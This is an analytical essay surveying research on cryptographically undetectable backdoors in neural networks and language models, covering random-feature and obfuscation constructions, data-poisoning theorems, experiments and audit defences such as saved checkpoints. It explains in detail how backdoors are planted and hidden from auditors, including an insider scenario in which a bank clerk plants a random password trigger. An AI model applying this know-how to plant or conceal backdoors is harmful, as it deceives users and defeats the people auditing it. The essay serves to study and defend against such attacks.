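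At first the key flipped only 86.9% of decisions, although by the theorem it should flip practically all of them. The values ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ were not close enough to half-integers. The proof allows an error of *d*^(−b), where *d* is the number of coordinates the key touches and the planter can make *b* as large as necessary. The researchers' program had set *b* to 1, the smallest value that met its other conditions, which allows an error of a tenth in each unit. Over 1,200 units the proof's bound on the combined error is √1200/10, or about 3.5, which can easily exceed the weighted sum that decides the answer. With *b* = 3 the key flipped at least 99.8% of decisions, and the statistical tests still found no difference from a clean network.

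The tighter setting made the simplest sampling method impractical. That method draws ordinary normal vectors and discards those that miss the half-integers. With a key of 32 or more coordinates, it would have needed between ten million and a hundred million draws to fill the first layer. Collins and colleagues worked out a formula that samples the layers directly, without discarding any draws. Their code is public, so an insider could reuse it.

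Planting a backdoor that works is therefore easy, but planting one that is secure is harder. The smallest key the researchers tested touched five of 64 coordinates. There are about 7.6 million ways to choose five coordinates out of 64, and by a rough count, a million trial directions for each choice would include one close to the key. The auditor can check a trial key by computing its weighted sum with each of the 1,200 rows and seeing whether the results cluster near half-integers. That makes about ten trillion trials, which a modern graphics processor could finish in hours. The researchers' tests would not have revealed this weakness, because none of them searched for a key. Their largest key touched 40 of 128 coordinates. There are more than 10³³ ways to choose those, so this search is infeasible for that key, though a better one might work.

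Using sizes that cryptographers trust would require a very large network if the trigger also had to be inconspicuous. The lattice encryption standard ML-KEM works in dimensions from 512 to 1,024, though these are a rough guide at best because it was not designed with CLWE in mind. With *c* = 2, a key that alters 512 coordinates needs an input of 262,144 coordinates, the number of pixels in a 512-by-512 greyscale picture. The proof also requires at least as many hidden units as input coordinates, so the first layer would have about 69 billion weights. The planter could use a much smaller network by letting the key alter most of the input.

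### Whether the key gives its holder any power

An undetectable backdoor may give its key-holder little advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage as "strength", which compares the key-holder's power over the outputs with that of the best efficient outsider who has the whole model. In their construction, the key-holder can find two different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Strength is then the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the gap the key-holder achieves. A value above one means the key-holder can achieve a smaller gap than any efficient outsider. This strength grows exponentially with the ratio of columns to rows in the first layer.

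A later analysis puts the strength of the 2022 random-feature backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues below one, because someone without the key can outdo the key-holder. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analysed what someone without the key could do.

The experiments by Collins and colleagues contain a hint of this. As a control, they added a random fake key to the inputs, and it flipped 48.9% of decisions. They treat this as the chance level and conclude that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But it also means that an outsider who adds random offsets has about an even chance of flipping the decision with each one, and will need about two attempts on average.

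Her offset can also be much smaller than the key. Under the formula for the hidden units, moving an input by a distance *r* leaves a correlation of exp(−2π²r²) between a unit's old and new outputs, which is below 1% at *r* = ½. Changing a single coordinate by ½ therefore makes the hidden layer's new output almost uncorrelated with its old one, and the new decision is close to random unless there are training examples near the altered input. The real key in the main experiment changed ten coordinates and had length 2√10, or about 6.3.

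Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that the key changes an input far less than an ordinary adversarial example must. They estimated that an ordinary adversarial example needs a change of about √*d* for an input with *d* coordinates. But that figure is an upper bound, taken from theorems showing that a typical input lies within roughly √*d* of the point where the decision changes. In this network, a typical input lies much closer to that point.

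This doesn't weaken the proof of undetectability, but it changes the threat to the bank. If the loan classifier used random features of this kind, an applicant wouldn't need Snoogle's service. She could make small random changes to her application and resubmit it until the bank approved it. With the key, she would avoid the failed attempts, which matters if the bank accepts only one application per customer.

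The signature check is more valuable to its holder. An outsider may find ordinary adversarial examples in the underlying classifier unless it is robust, but the key-holder can get any answer on any input either way. Anyone who plants it for that reason has to be sure that no auditor will read the weights.

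## Whether the proofs reach deep networks and language models

The 2022 white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, in which training does not change the random input weights. The models AI companies deploy have dozens of layers, and training changes nearly all their weights.

Training can't expose a backdoor that someone planted in the starting weights. As with random features, a test that detected the backdoor in the finished model could also detect tampering with the random draws, and the cryptographic assumption rules out detecting such tampering. This holds for any efficient training program and any number of layers. But training can break the backdoor by destroying the exact relation between the first-layer weights and the key.

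To put a backdoor in a deep network, someone therefore has to protect the secret from training or plant the backdoor after training. Five later works try one of these approaches, but only some prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

### Obfuscated networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues plant the backdoor after training and hide it by obfuscating the whole network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. To apply it, they convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a neural network.

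The guarantee doesn't hide a backdoor by itself, because a backdoored model computes a slightly different function from the honest one. But adding a check that no input can pass leaves the honest model's function unchanged, so after obfuscation no efficient test can tell whether the check was added. If one-way functions exist, that check can be built so that nobody without the secret key can distinguish it from one that the key does pass. An obfuscated model with a working backdoor therefore looks like an obfuscated honest model.

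Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, this kind of backdoor is possible for any training method that ends with an obfuscation step. The backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether a natural training procedure could allow both properties at once, and this result only partly answers them because the procedure is not natural. The honest company has to obfuscate its models too, which Kalavasis and colleagues justify by saying that companies want to protect their intellectual property and training data. But if every other model is an ordinary network, an auditor can identify the one made of scrambled logic gates as suspicious without testing for backdoors.

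Cryptographers have candidate constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting backdoors as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". Kalavasis and colleagues also think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures, so they consider only procedures that obfuscate the model. Premise 2 would therefore hold for a company that released only obfuscated models, though an internal auditor there could still ask for the network as it was before obfuscation.

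Kalavasis and colleagues need one more assumption to extend their result to language models. Text has no spare digits in which to hide a signal, and a changed letter is visible, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that reads normally. Given such a function, they obtain an undetectable backdoor for language models, again provided that the honest model is obfuscated.

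### Cryptography written into transformer weights

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) build a backdoor into a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They compile a cryptographic function into transformer modules, so the model's own weights compute it. Even an adversary who has all the weights cannot elicit the backdoored behavior. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the construction is not fully undetectable to an auditor who reads the weights.

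This result is more relevant than that of Kalavasis and colleagues because the honest model can be an ordinary transformer. It is weaker because the backdoor's circuit performs exact logical operations, which are likely to stand out in the weights. As with the signature check, an auditor gains nothing by searching for triggers and has to look for the circuit itself. A company that tests its models only with prompts is no more likely to find this backdoor than an undetectable one.

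### A frozen random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation, and their honest models are networks that someone might plausibly train. Their theorem covers feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, of any depth, under three constraints:

1. The first layer is a frozen *m*-by-*n* table of normally distributed random numbers, with *m* much smaller than *n*.
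2. The later layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances, so they don't merge different signals.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The first constraint determines the payload. Adding the key to an input barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers receive only that output, so the model processes two different inputs almost identically. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision.

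A collision helps someone who already has an input with the right outcome and wants to change the input without changing the outcome. It would not help an applicant whom the bank has refused, because the altered application would get the same score. For example, a system might recognise banned pictures by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent their content. The key-holder could alter pixels throughout a harmless picture, and the system would still match it with the original. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that collisions could cause false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems.

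The third constraint makes collisions hard for outsiders to find. A layer that turns *n* numbers into fewer than *n* has to map many inputs to the same output. If inputs could be any fractions, anyone could quickly find exact collisions by having a computer solve *m* linear equations in *n* unknowns. When inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, most solutions of those equations are not allowed, and rounding them stops the outputs from matching. Finding a close enough collision is then as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

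The second constraint extends this hardness from the first layer to the whole network. If later layers merged different signals, an outsider might find collisions there without attacking the first layer. The proof of undetectability relies only on the first constraint.

The theorem bounds both quantities that matter to the planter. Apart from logarithmic factors, the auditor's advantage is at most of order √(*m*/*n*), as before, and the backdoor's strength is at least of order

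2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Both bounds improve as *n*/*m* grows, so the planter doesn't have to trade secrecy for power. The price is that the honest network must compress its input more severely.

A layer that compresses 10,000 coordinates to 100 gives a strength of about 10²⁷/β, ignoring the constants that the theorem leaves open. The simple test that adds up squared weights would have an advantage of about 0.03. But β may be large. Each layer of leaky ReLU, a common activation function that multiplies negative values by 0.01 and leaves positive ones unchanged, can multiply β by 100. Five such layers could reduce the strength by a factor of 10¹⁰, to about 10¹⁷. In the clothing experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, which compressed 784 coordinates to 256, the same formula gives only about 0.02 before dividing by β, so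 the theorem doesn't guarantee the key-holder any advantage over outsiders at that size.

Bogdanov and colleagues measured far greater strength in separate tests on single layers. With 100 columns and 10 rows, the planted key left a remainder of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other algorithms left 0.03. But the researchers proved statistical undetectability only for keys of moderate precision. With keys as precise as those in the tests, they acknowledge that an auditor with unlimited computing power could tell planted layers from honest ones. They consider it plausible that efficient auditors could not, which would make the planted layers computationally undetectable.

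Few deployed networks meet the three constraints. A classifier with ten categories violates the second constraint because its final layer, which has ten outputs, has to merge different signals, so Bogdanov and colleagues built an embedding model instead. With a simple linear classifier on top, it sorted about 89% of the clothing pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, which shows that the constraints allow useful learning.

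Language models satisfy the third constraint because text consists of discrete symbols, but they fail the first. Their first layer is normally a table of word-fragment vectors that training adjusts along with the rest of the model, and a single adjustment would probably ruin a cancellation accurate to one part in billions. They also fail the second constraint because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so a signal and one twice as large come out practically the same.

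The result bears more directly on systems that use random projections to shrink data before processing it. Bogdanov and colleagues remark that the backdoor is in the projection itself, whatever comes after it. If the later layers merge signals, the key still works as long as those layers don't magnify small differences too much, but the proof that outsiders can't do the same without it no longer holds.

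### Classifiers that someone has already trained

An insider who can write to stored weights usually finds a model that colleagues trained normally. Two works from May 2026 start from such a model.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues alter only the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier. They add random noise to some of the weights, plus a small component along a secret direction that has few non-zero coordinates. The trigger is a fixed pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of its 255 brightness steps. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem that the 2022 construction for ReLU networks also relies on.

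As the layers get wider, the advantage of any efficient test tends to zero. It need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense, because known algorithms solve Sparse PCA in less than exponential time. The step from one altered layer to several is also less convincing than the rest. The secret direction in each layer depends on random coefficients in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue in outline that this doesn't help the auditor because she can't efficiently recover the coefficients, but a test can sometimes exploit such values without recovering them.

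They planted the backdoor in three architectures, each trained on three sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen category in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases. On traffic signs, the rate was between 60.8% and 75.0% and varied greatly from run to run. Fine-tuning the altered layers on a few hundred clean pictures left two of the three CIFAR-10 backdoors with success rates above 99%, but it cut the rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for one architecture trained on house numbers.

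Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 in telling these classifiers from the noise-only copies. Each estimate is the absolute difference between two rates, each measured on ten models, so even a detector that flagged three models in ten at random would average about 0.16. The best of the three detectors reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations, but ten models of each kind are too few to show whether that was luck.

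A much cruder test, measuring accuracy on clean pictures, does better in at least one case. Backdoored ResNet-18 networks averaged 78.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs. The noise-only copies averaged 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If both spreads are roughly normal, an auditor who flags every network that scores below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored ones and flag almost none of the others. The theorem rules out such a test in the limit of very wide layers, so these networks must have been too narrow, or the planted component too strong, for the limit to describe them.

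Choudhary and colleagues report a general accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points, though their individual results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The smallest loss was in a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, so the accuracy test would work less well there. The test also requires the auditor to know how accurate an honestly trained network would have been. She can look that up for a standard image dataset, but not for a new model trained on private data.

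Eggen and colleagues do without a proof to stay closer to real networks. Any network that separates two classes has learned an internal direction that leads from one to the other. They strengthen such a direction in the weights, then compute a trigger that pushes images along it. They argue that this adds nothing foreign to the model, because the attacker only strengthens what the network learned in training.

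In one experiment on pictures of blood cells, the trigger made the backdoored network mistake one cell type for another 96% of the time, compared with 19% for a clean network. Both networks classified 98% of unaltered pictures correctly. Results were weaker in other experiments. The trigger made a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 classify cars as trucks 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it, so an attacker would have gained little by changing the weights. In a network trained on tissue samples, the backdoor lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 84%.

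Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test can distinguish the altered weights from honest ones, even if the auditor can estimate which direction the attacker strengthened and knows by how much. They say they have no full proof, and they can't yet specify the settings. The 2022 proof doesn't carry over, because it requires a random secret direction and honest weights with a known distribution. Eggen and colleagues' experiments support the conjecture only indirectly. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector, missed all sixteen backdoors, but it reconstructs triggers from the model's behaviour, and the conjecture is about tests on the weights.

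None of the five works proves white-box undetectability for a language model that a company has trained and stored in the ordinary way. Someone who takes the theorems as a warning can reply that the proofs have advanced a lot since 2022, from networks with one hidden layer to parts of a vision transformer, and that the lack of a proof doesn't give anyone a way to detect backdoors. This reply has some merit, because the main obstacle to a proof also hinders detection.

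### The missing honest model

Undetectability is always relative to an honest training procedure. In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, that procedure is efficient and the auditor knows it, so she can run it as often as she likes and study the results before she examines the suspect model.

Nobody can do this for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, because a company trains it once at great expense. An honest distribution still exists in principle, consisting of all the models that the same code and data would have produced with other random draws. But the company has at most one sample from it, and no one can describe the rest. Eggen and colleagues note that describing the weights of trained networks analytically remains an open problem.

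Without knowing what honestly trained models look like, a cryptographer can't prove that a backdoored model resembles them. An auditor who finds an unusually strong direction in some layer likewise can't tell how often honest training would have produced one like it. The direction could be a planted component or something the model learned, and Eggen and colleagues know of no general way to determine which.

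Each construction deals with the gap differently. The frozen first layer has a known distribution because training never changes it. Obfuscation removes nearly every difference between models except what they compute. Choudhary and colleagues create their own reference by adding noise to the original classifier. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce such a classifier, so the proof does not compare the backdoored model with an honest one.

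Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. The noise-only copy gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector must pass it. Since no efficient test can tell the copy from the backdoored model, a sound detector must pass the backdoored model too. It doesn't matter whether anyone would produce the copy, because one counterexample refutes a claim about all detectors.

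Apart from a larger limitation, the argument has a small flaw because the copies don't behave exactly like the originals. The proof covers only inputs that the original classifies with some margin, and in the experiments the copies and originals classified between 97.17% and 99.97% of pictures the same way.

The proof is limited because an auditor need not be sound in this sense. Suppose a company examines 1,000 classifiers, of which 990 are honest and have no added noise, while ten are backdoored and have added noise. An auditor who rejects every classifier with unexplained noise catches all ten and makes no mistakes. As the theorem requires, she would also reject harmless copies that contain only noise, but there are none among the thousand. The proof shows that she can't find a backdoor hidden in the noise once she has accepted noise as harmless, but it leaves open whether she could detect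 the noise itself by inspecting the weights.

If the company's release process added noise of this kind to every model, the reference would be real and the objection would no longer apply. The same is true if the process obfuscated every model. Whether an insider can hide a backdoor among honest models therefore depends on how the company prepares them, and the company can take auditing into account when it decides how to do so.

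### What saved weights add

Eggen and colleagues assume that the auditor has no clean model and can't train one, because she lacks the computing power, the expertise or the full training data. This assumption fits a customer who receives a model from a supplier, but not a company that audits its own model, because the company can keep checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). A checkpoint from before the backdoor was planted is clean, and it differs from other clean models because the suspect model should have descended from it by known steps.

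How much it helps depends on when the secret entered.

| Construction | Honest model in the comparison | When the secret enters | What weights saved before release can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated network | An honest network after obfuscation | At obfuscation | The network before the backdoor, but comparing it with the release means repeating the obfuscation |
| Circuit in transformer weights | None, since the backdoor is not fully undetectable | When someone writes the circuit into the weights | The added circuit |
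| Frozen random first layer | The same training with honest draws | Before training starts | Nothing, because every checkpoint contains the secret |
| Noise with a hidden component | The original classifier with noise alone | After training | That someone changed the last layers |
| Strengthened direction | The unknown distribution of trained networks | After training | That someone changed only the output layer |

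The proof by Choudhary and colleagues for the hidden component holds even if the auditor knows the original weights. Subtracting them from the weights of the model she is auditing leaves either pure noise or noise with a faint component in it, and deciding which is the Sparse PCA problem. But she can detect tampering without solving that problem. If the company's records contain no step that adds noise to the last layers, any difference shows that someone altered the model without authority. The insider would then have to explain the alteration, even though under the theorem the auditor couldn't prove it was a backdoor.

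The backdoor of Eggen and colleagues is vulnerable in the same way. The finished model differs from its clean counterpart only in the output layer, whereas ordinary training changes weights throughout the network. A change confined to one layer would be obvious in a comparison with the last checkpoint.

Checkpoints can't reveal tampering with the starting draws, so an auditor has to check those draws against a recorded seed. A company that keeps trustworthy seeds and checkpoints can therefore check both the start and the end of training. These records are trustworthy only if the insider can't replace them without being detected. The company can detect a replacement by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record where the insider can't access it.

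Almost every weight changes between two successive checkpoints even without tampering, so the auditor has to check whether the recorded data and code account for the difference. She can do this by rerunning the training from one checkpoint to the next. With 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, rerunning ten intervals chosen at random would add about 1% to the computation used for training. An insider who altered the code during a single interval would escape this check 99% of the time, but one who had to keep the alteration in place for a fifth of the training would be caught about 89% of the time.

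But reruns don't match exactly. Large training runs spread their arithmetic over many processors, which may add the same numbers in a different order, so the rounding errors differ and can grow from step to step. The auditor therefore has to allow for some discrepancy. Within that tolerance, the noisy reference of Choudhary and colleagues is no longer artificial, because reruns without tampering also scatter around the recorded weights. An insider could try to hide a component in that scatter, but it would have to be very small if the intervals were short. Choudhary and colleagues scaled their noise to the natural spread of the weights, which is far larger than a rounding error, and their experiments don't show that a backdoor could work on a much smaller scale.

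A rerun also checks only that the program did what the records describe. If the insider poisoned the training data and left the code and random numbers alone, the rerun would use the same poisoned examples and reproduce the backdoored weights, so the auditor would find nothing wrong.

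## Whether poisoned training data can plant a cryptographic backdoor

When an insider poisons the training data, the company's own training program, not the insider, writes the backdoor into the model by learning the secret rule from the insider's examples. The insider can therefore plant only rules that the program can learn, and cryptographers design their rules so that nobody can learn them from examples. Kaneko formalized this argument as a theorem in October 2026.

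### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko calls the secret rule a verifier, which outputs yes if an input is a trigger and no otherwise. In poisoning, as Kaneko defines it, the training program receives a batch of inputs labelled by the verifier. Everything else it receives, including the architecture, starting weights, random numbers and settings, must be something that a person could have chosen without knowing the secret. The attacker may run the training and decide what kind of inputs go into the batch, such as making half of them triggers, but the backdoor must then work on new inputs of the same kind.

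A backdoor works if the model produces the payload on nearly all triggers and on almost no other inputs. The second condition is needed because a model that always produces the payload would meet the first without distinguishing triggers from other inputs.

The proof has four steps:

1. The attacker labels a batch of inputs with the verifier and runs the training program on it.
2. If the backdoor works, the finished model produces the payload on a fresh input when the verifier would answer yes, and behaves normally when it would answer no, apart from a few errors.
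3. Anyone can therefore predict the verifier's answer on a fresh input by running the model and checking for the payload.
4. A procedure that takes labelled examples and then predicts the labels of fresh inputs is a learner. Training the model and checking for the payload is such a procedure, so it has learned the verifier.

If the model misses 3% of triggers and mistakes 1% of other inputs for triggers, the learner's error rate is between 1% and 3%, depending on how common triggers are.

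If no efficient program can learn the verifier from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because a procedure that did so would be a program that learns the verifier from examples. If poisoning can install the verifier, a defender never needs more labelled examples than the attacker used to learn nearly the same rule. For example, if the attacker used 1,000, a defender with 1,000 of the same kind can run the same training program on them and get a model that follows nearly that rule.

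Poisoned training data can't teach a model to check a message authentication code. In such a code, the sender computes a short tag from a message and a secret key, and the receiver uses the same key to check the tag. The tags look random to anyone without the key, however many tagged messages they have seen. So even if an insider added a million correctly tagged examples to the training data, no efficient training program would learn to recognise a valid tag on a new message.

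Giving the model the key does not help the attacker either. An auditor with white-box access can read a key in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the theorem applies. Kaneko extends the argument to the poisoning of preference data, which companies use to teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

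### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. Each score is the average of the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on other inputs, so guessing gives 0.5.

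Each input in the first experiment was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The verifier multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products, and divided the total by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random.

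| Secret weights | Triggers in the training data | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Sparse | 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Sparse | 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 |
| Sparse | 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Dense | 10,000 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker kept the weights secret in both versions, so secrecy alone did not protect the sparse rule. With the dense rule, the attacked models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on their own training examples, which means they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. The attacked Llama model produced the payload on 30% of new triggers and 30% of the other inputs, so its rate on triggers is not evidence of even a weak backdoor.

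Sixteen weights are too few to make the dense rule cryptographically hard, so Kaneko relies on the known difficulty of learning such rules with gradient-based training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning could not install this rule, which is what matters for an insider who depends on fine-tuning. Some other efficient program might still be able to install it.

The second experiment used triggers closer to those in earlier work on backdoors. An input was a trigger if it contained all of *k* secret strings, with *k* from 1 to 10, and the other inputs included near misses that lacked at least one string. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to bring their error down to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of roughly a factor of three. The typical numbers were the same or one step apart, which confirms the predicted match only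 loosely. The proof guarantees an exact match only for a defender who reruns the attacker's training procedure, whereas Kaneko's defender trained a model to answer yes or no.

The third experiment covered three published attacks whose triggers are harder to describe than a list of strings.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | A sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
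| StyleBkd | A writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | A statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but a defender with labelled examples could reconstruct them about as easily as an attacker could install them. The payload also appeared on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger, which is far too often for an insider who wants to stay hidden.

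### Where the labelled examples come from

In the proof, the defender reruns the training program on her own examples and never uses the suspect model's weights. The theorem therefore shows that triggered examples reveal the rule, but not that the weights do. Kaneko says the results concern only reconstruction, not detection, elicitation or removal.

After an attack, investigators can look through the logs, so it is reasonable to assume that the defender has labelled examples. An auditor who inspects a model before release usually has none. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get such examples from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but acknowledges that an attacker can make this hard by using rare or disguised triggers.

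In part of the second experiment, the defender started without any labelled examples. Kaneko ran Piccolo, an existing method for reconstructing triggers, on the backdoored model to generate possible triggers, then labelled each one by whether the model produced the payload. With one or two secret strings, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, usually failed even with 10,000. But Piccolo searched for inputs that made the known payload likely, so an auditor who didn't know the payload would have to guess it first.

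Being able to reconstruct a rule also doesn't guarantee being able to satisfy it. In some signature schemes, including the one Ethereum uses for transactions, anyone can compute the public checking key from signed messages. A training program written to exploit this could take a few signed examples, compute the key and build a signature check into the model. This would count as poisoning under Kaneko's definition. A defender with signed examples could reconstruct the check and block every trigger, but only the holder of the secret key could make new triggers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a non-replicable backdoor planted by poisoning. Ordinary gradient descent is very unlikely to learn the necessary arithmetic, so this is more a gap in the theorem than a practical threat.

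### A random password

Suppose the bank fine-tunes a language model to assess loan applications, and every application carries a random 128-bit reference number, written as 32 characters from 0–9 and a–f. The clerk who earlier used a street name as the trigger picks one such number as a password and adds 200 invented applications to the training data. These all carry the clerk's number, list low incomes and are marked "approve". Suppose also that the model learns the rule exactly, so that it approves any application with the clerk's number and treats all others as before.

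This rule is easy to learn from examples. A defender with two triggered applications can see that they share a reference number, which honest applications never do. She needs far fewer examples than the clerk's 200, as the theorem allows. An auditor with the training records doesn't need the theorem, because she can sort the applications by reference number and find the one that occurs 200 times.

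Nobody could feasibly guess the password without examples or records, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. At least until someone uses this backdoor, an auditor who can only send queries is no more likely to find it than to find a backdoor based on signatures. After that, anyone who has seen a triggered application can copy the number into another one, whereas a signature would be valid only for the original application.

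Poisoning can therefore plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will find, even though Kaneko's title says that poisoned backdoors are not cryptographic. Both are true because, under the definition, the defender has inputs of the same kind as the attacker's, and in this example those inputs contain the password.

The weights must contain enough information to recognise the number, but no theorem establishes whether an auditor can extract the number from them. Well-designed login systems store a one-way function of each password, so a thief who reads the file cannot easily recover the passwords. A model's weights could likewise store a one-way function of the number, and researchers have built such checks by hand in transformer weights. There is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to find that solution by itself.

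If the bank started obfuscating every model before release, as in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, that could hide the password from an auditor who reads the weights. If the poisoned data changed only the decisions for the clerk's number, then under similar cryptographic assumptions no efficient test could distinguish the released model from one trained on clean data. The clerk would have planted an undetectable backdoor through poisoned data alone. It would still be easy to reconstruct from examples, because two triggered applications would reveal the number.

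In practice, a model may not learn the rule exactly from poisoned data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in models and tested them with random selections of those tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In their smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Another family of models was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off harmful responses.

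If the model learned the password inexactly, an auditor could discover it. For example, if each correct character made approval slightly more likely, she could find the password one character at a time, trying 16 possibilities in each of 32 positions, for at most 512 trials. The clerk could guard against this by adding training applications whose numbers differ from the password in a character or two and labeling them with the honest decision. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training of this sort to make a trigger more precise.

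The evidence on extracting triggers from a model is mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that makes a model repeat memorised training examples and then looks for triggers among them. It caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that when a backdoored model generated text freely, only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. That backdoor's trigger was a way of writing about a subject, so the model had no fixed string to repeat.

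Contestants in a 2023 competition had the models' weights and the payloads but could not recover the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16 on a measure of how closely their guesses resembled the real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random sentences scored about 0.14. Contestants were much better at finding other inputs that produced the payloads, which would let an auditor make the model misbehave without learning the planted trigger.

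A newer method looks for triggers in the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it to identify part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, with the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions for comparison. The method failed against an attacker who trained the model to evade it. In its current form, it would also be poorly suited to finding the clerk's password, because it discards any candidate that contains digits or has fewer than three letters.

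Khilar presents these results as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but they answer a different question, because Kaneko's defender has triggered examples to work from and Khilar's auditor does not. Reading triggers from the weights provides evidence about what gradient descent leaves there, and the theorem implies nothing about that.

### Secrets that enter by other routes

Whether Kaneko's theorem applies depends on the installation channel as well as on what the rule is.

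| Installation channel | Example | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Yes |
| Specially chosen training inputs | Inputs optimised against a secret key | No |
| Random numbers used in training | The random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | No |
| Weights | A signature check or a cryptographic circuit written into the model | No |
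| Secret supplied with the input | A key in the system prompt | The defender can simply read the key |
| External program | A signature check on a remote server | No |

Specially chosen inputs matter most for an insider who controls the data, since that person usually controls the inputs as well as the labels. With the dense rule, for example, the answer for a list with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else is the first binary digit of the first secret weight. Replacing the 1 with 2 gives the second digit, 4 gives the third, and so on. Each weight has ten binary digits, so 160 labelled lists are enough to reveal all 16 weights.

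A training program that recognised these lists could compute the weights and install the rule exactly, but ordinary fine-tuning would probably just make the model memorise the 160 answers. An auditor who kept the training data could compute the weights as easily as the training program. A defender who has only random lists would still have to solve the hard problem of computing the weights from them. Kaneko's definition excludes this case because the training inputs differ in kind from those on which the backdoor has to work.

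If an AI agent can run code, an insider might add training examples in which the agent runs a standard signature checker on incoming text and obeys the text if the check passes. The model would only have to memorise the public key and learn when to run the checker, which is much easier than learning to verify signatures itself. Kaneko excludes backdoors that depend on an external program like this and treats defence against them as a matter of controlling the system's outside connections. Such a backdoor would be easier to notice than one inside the weights, because every check would appear in the agent's logs.

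### Checking one input at a time

Kaneko's defender has triggered examples and wants the whole rule. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender with no triggered examples and a smaller task. Given a model and one input, she has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
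2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger and may differ from the honest function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
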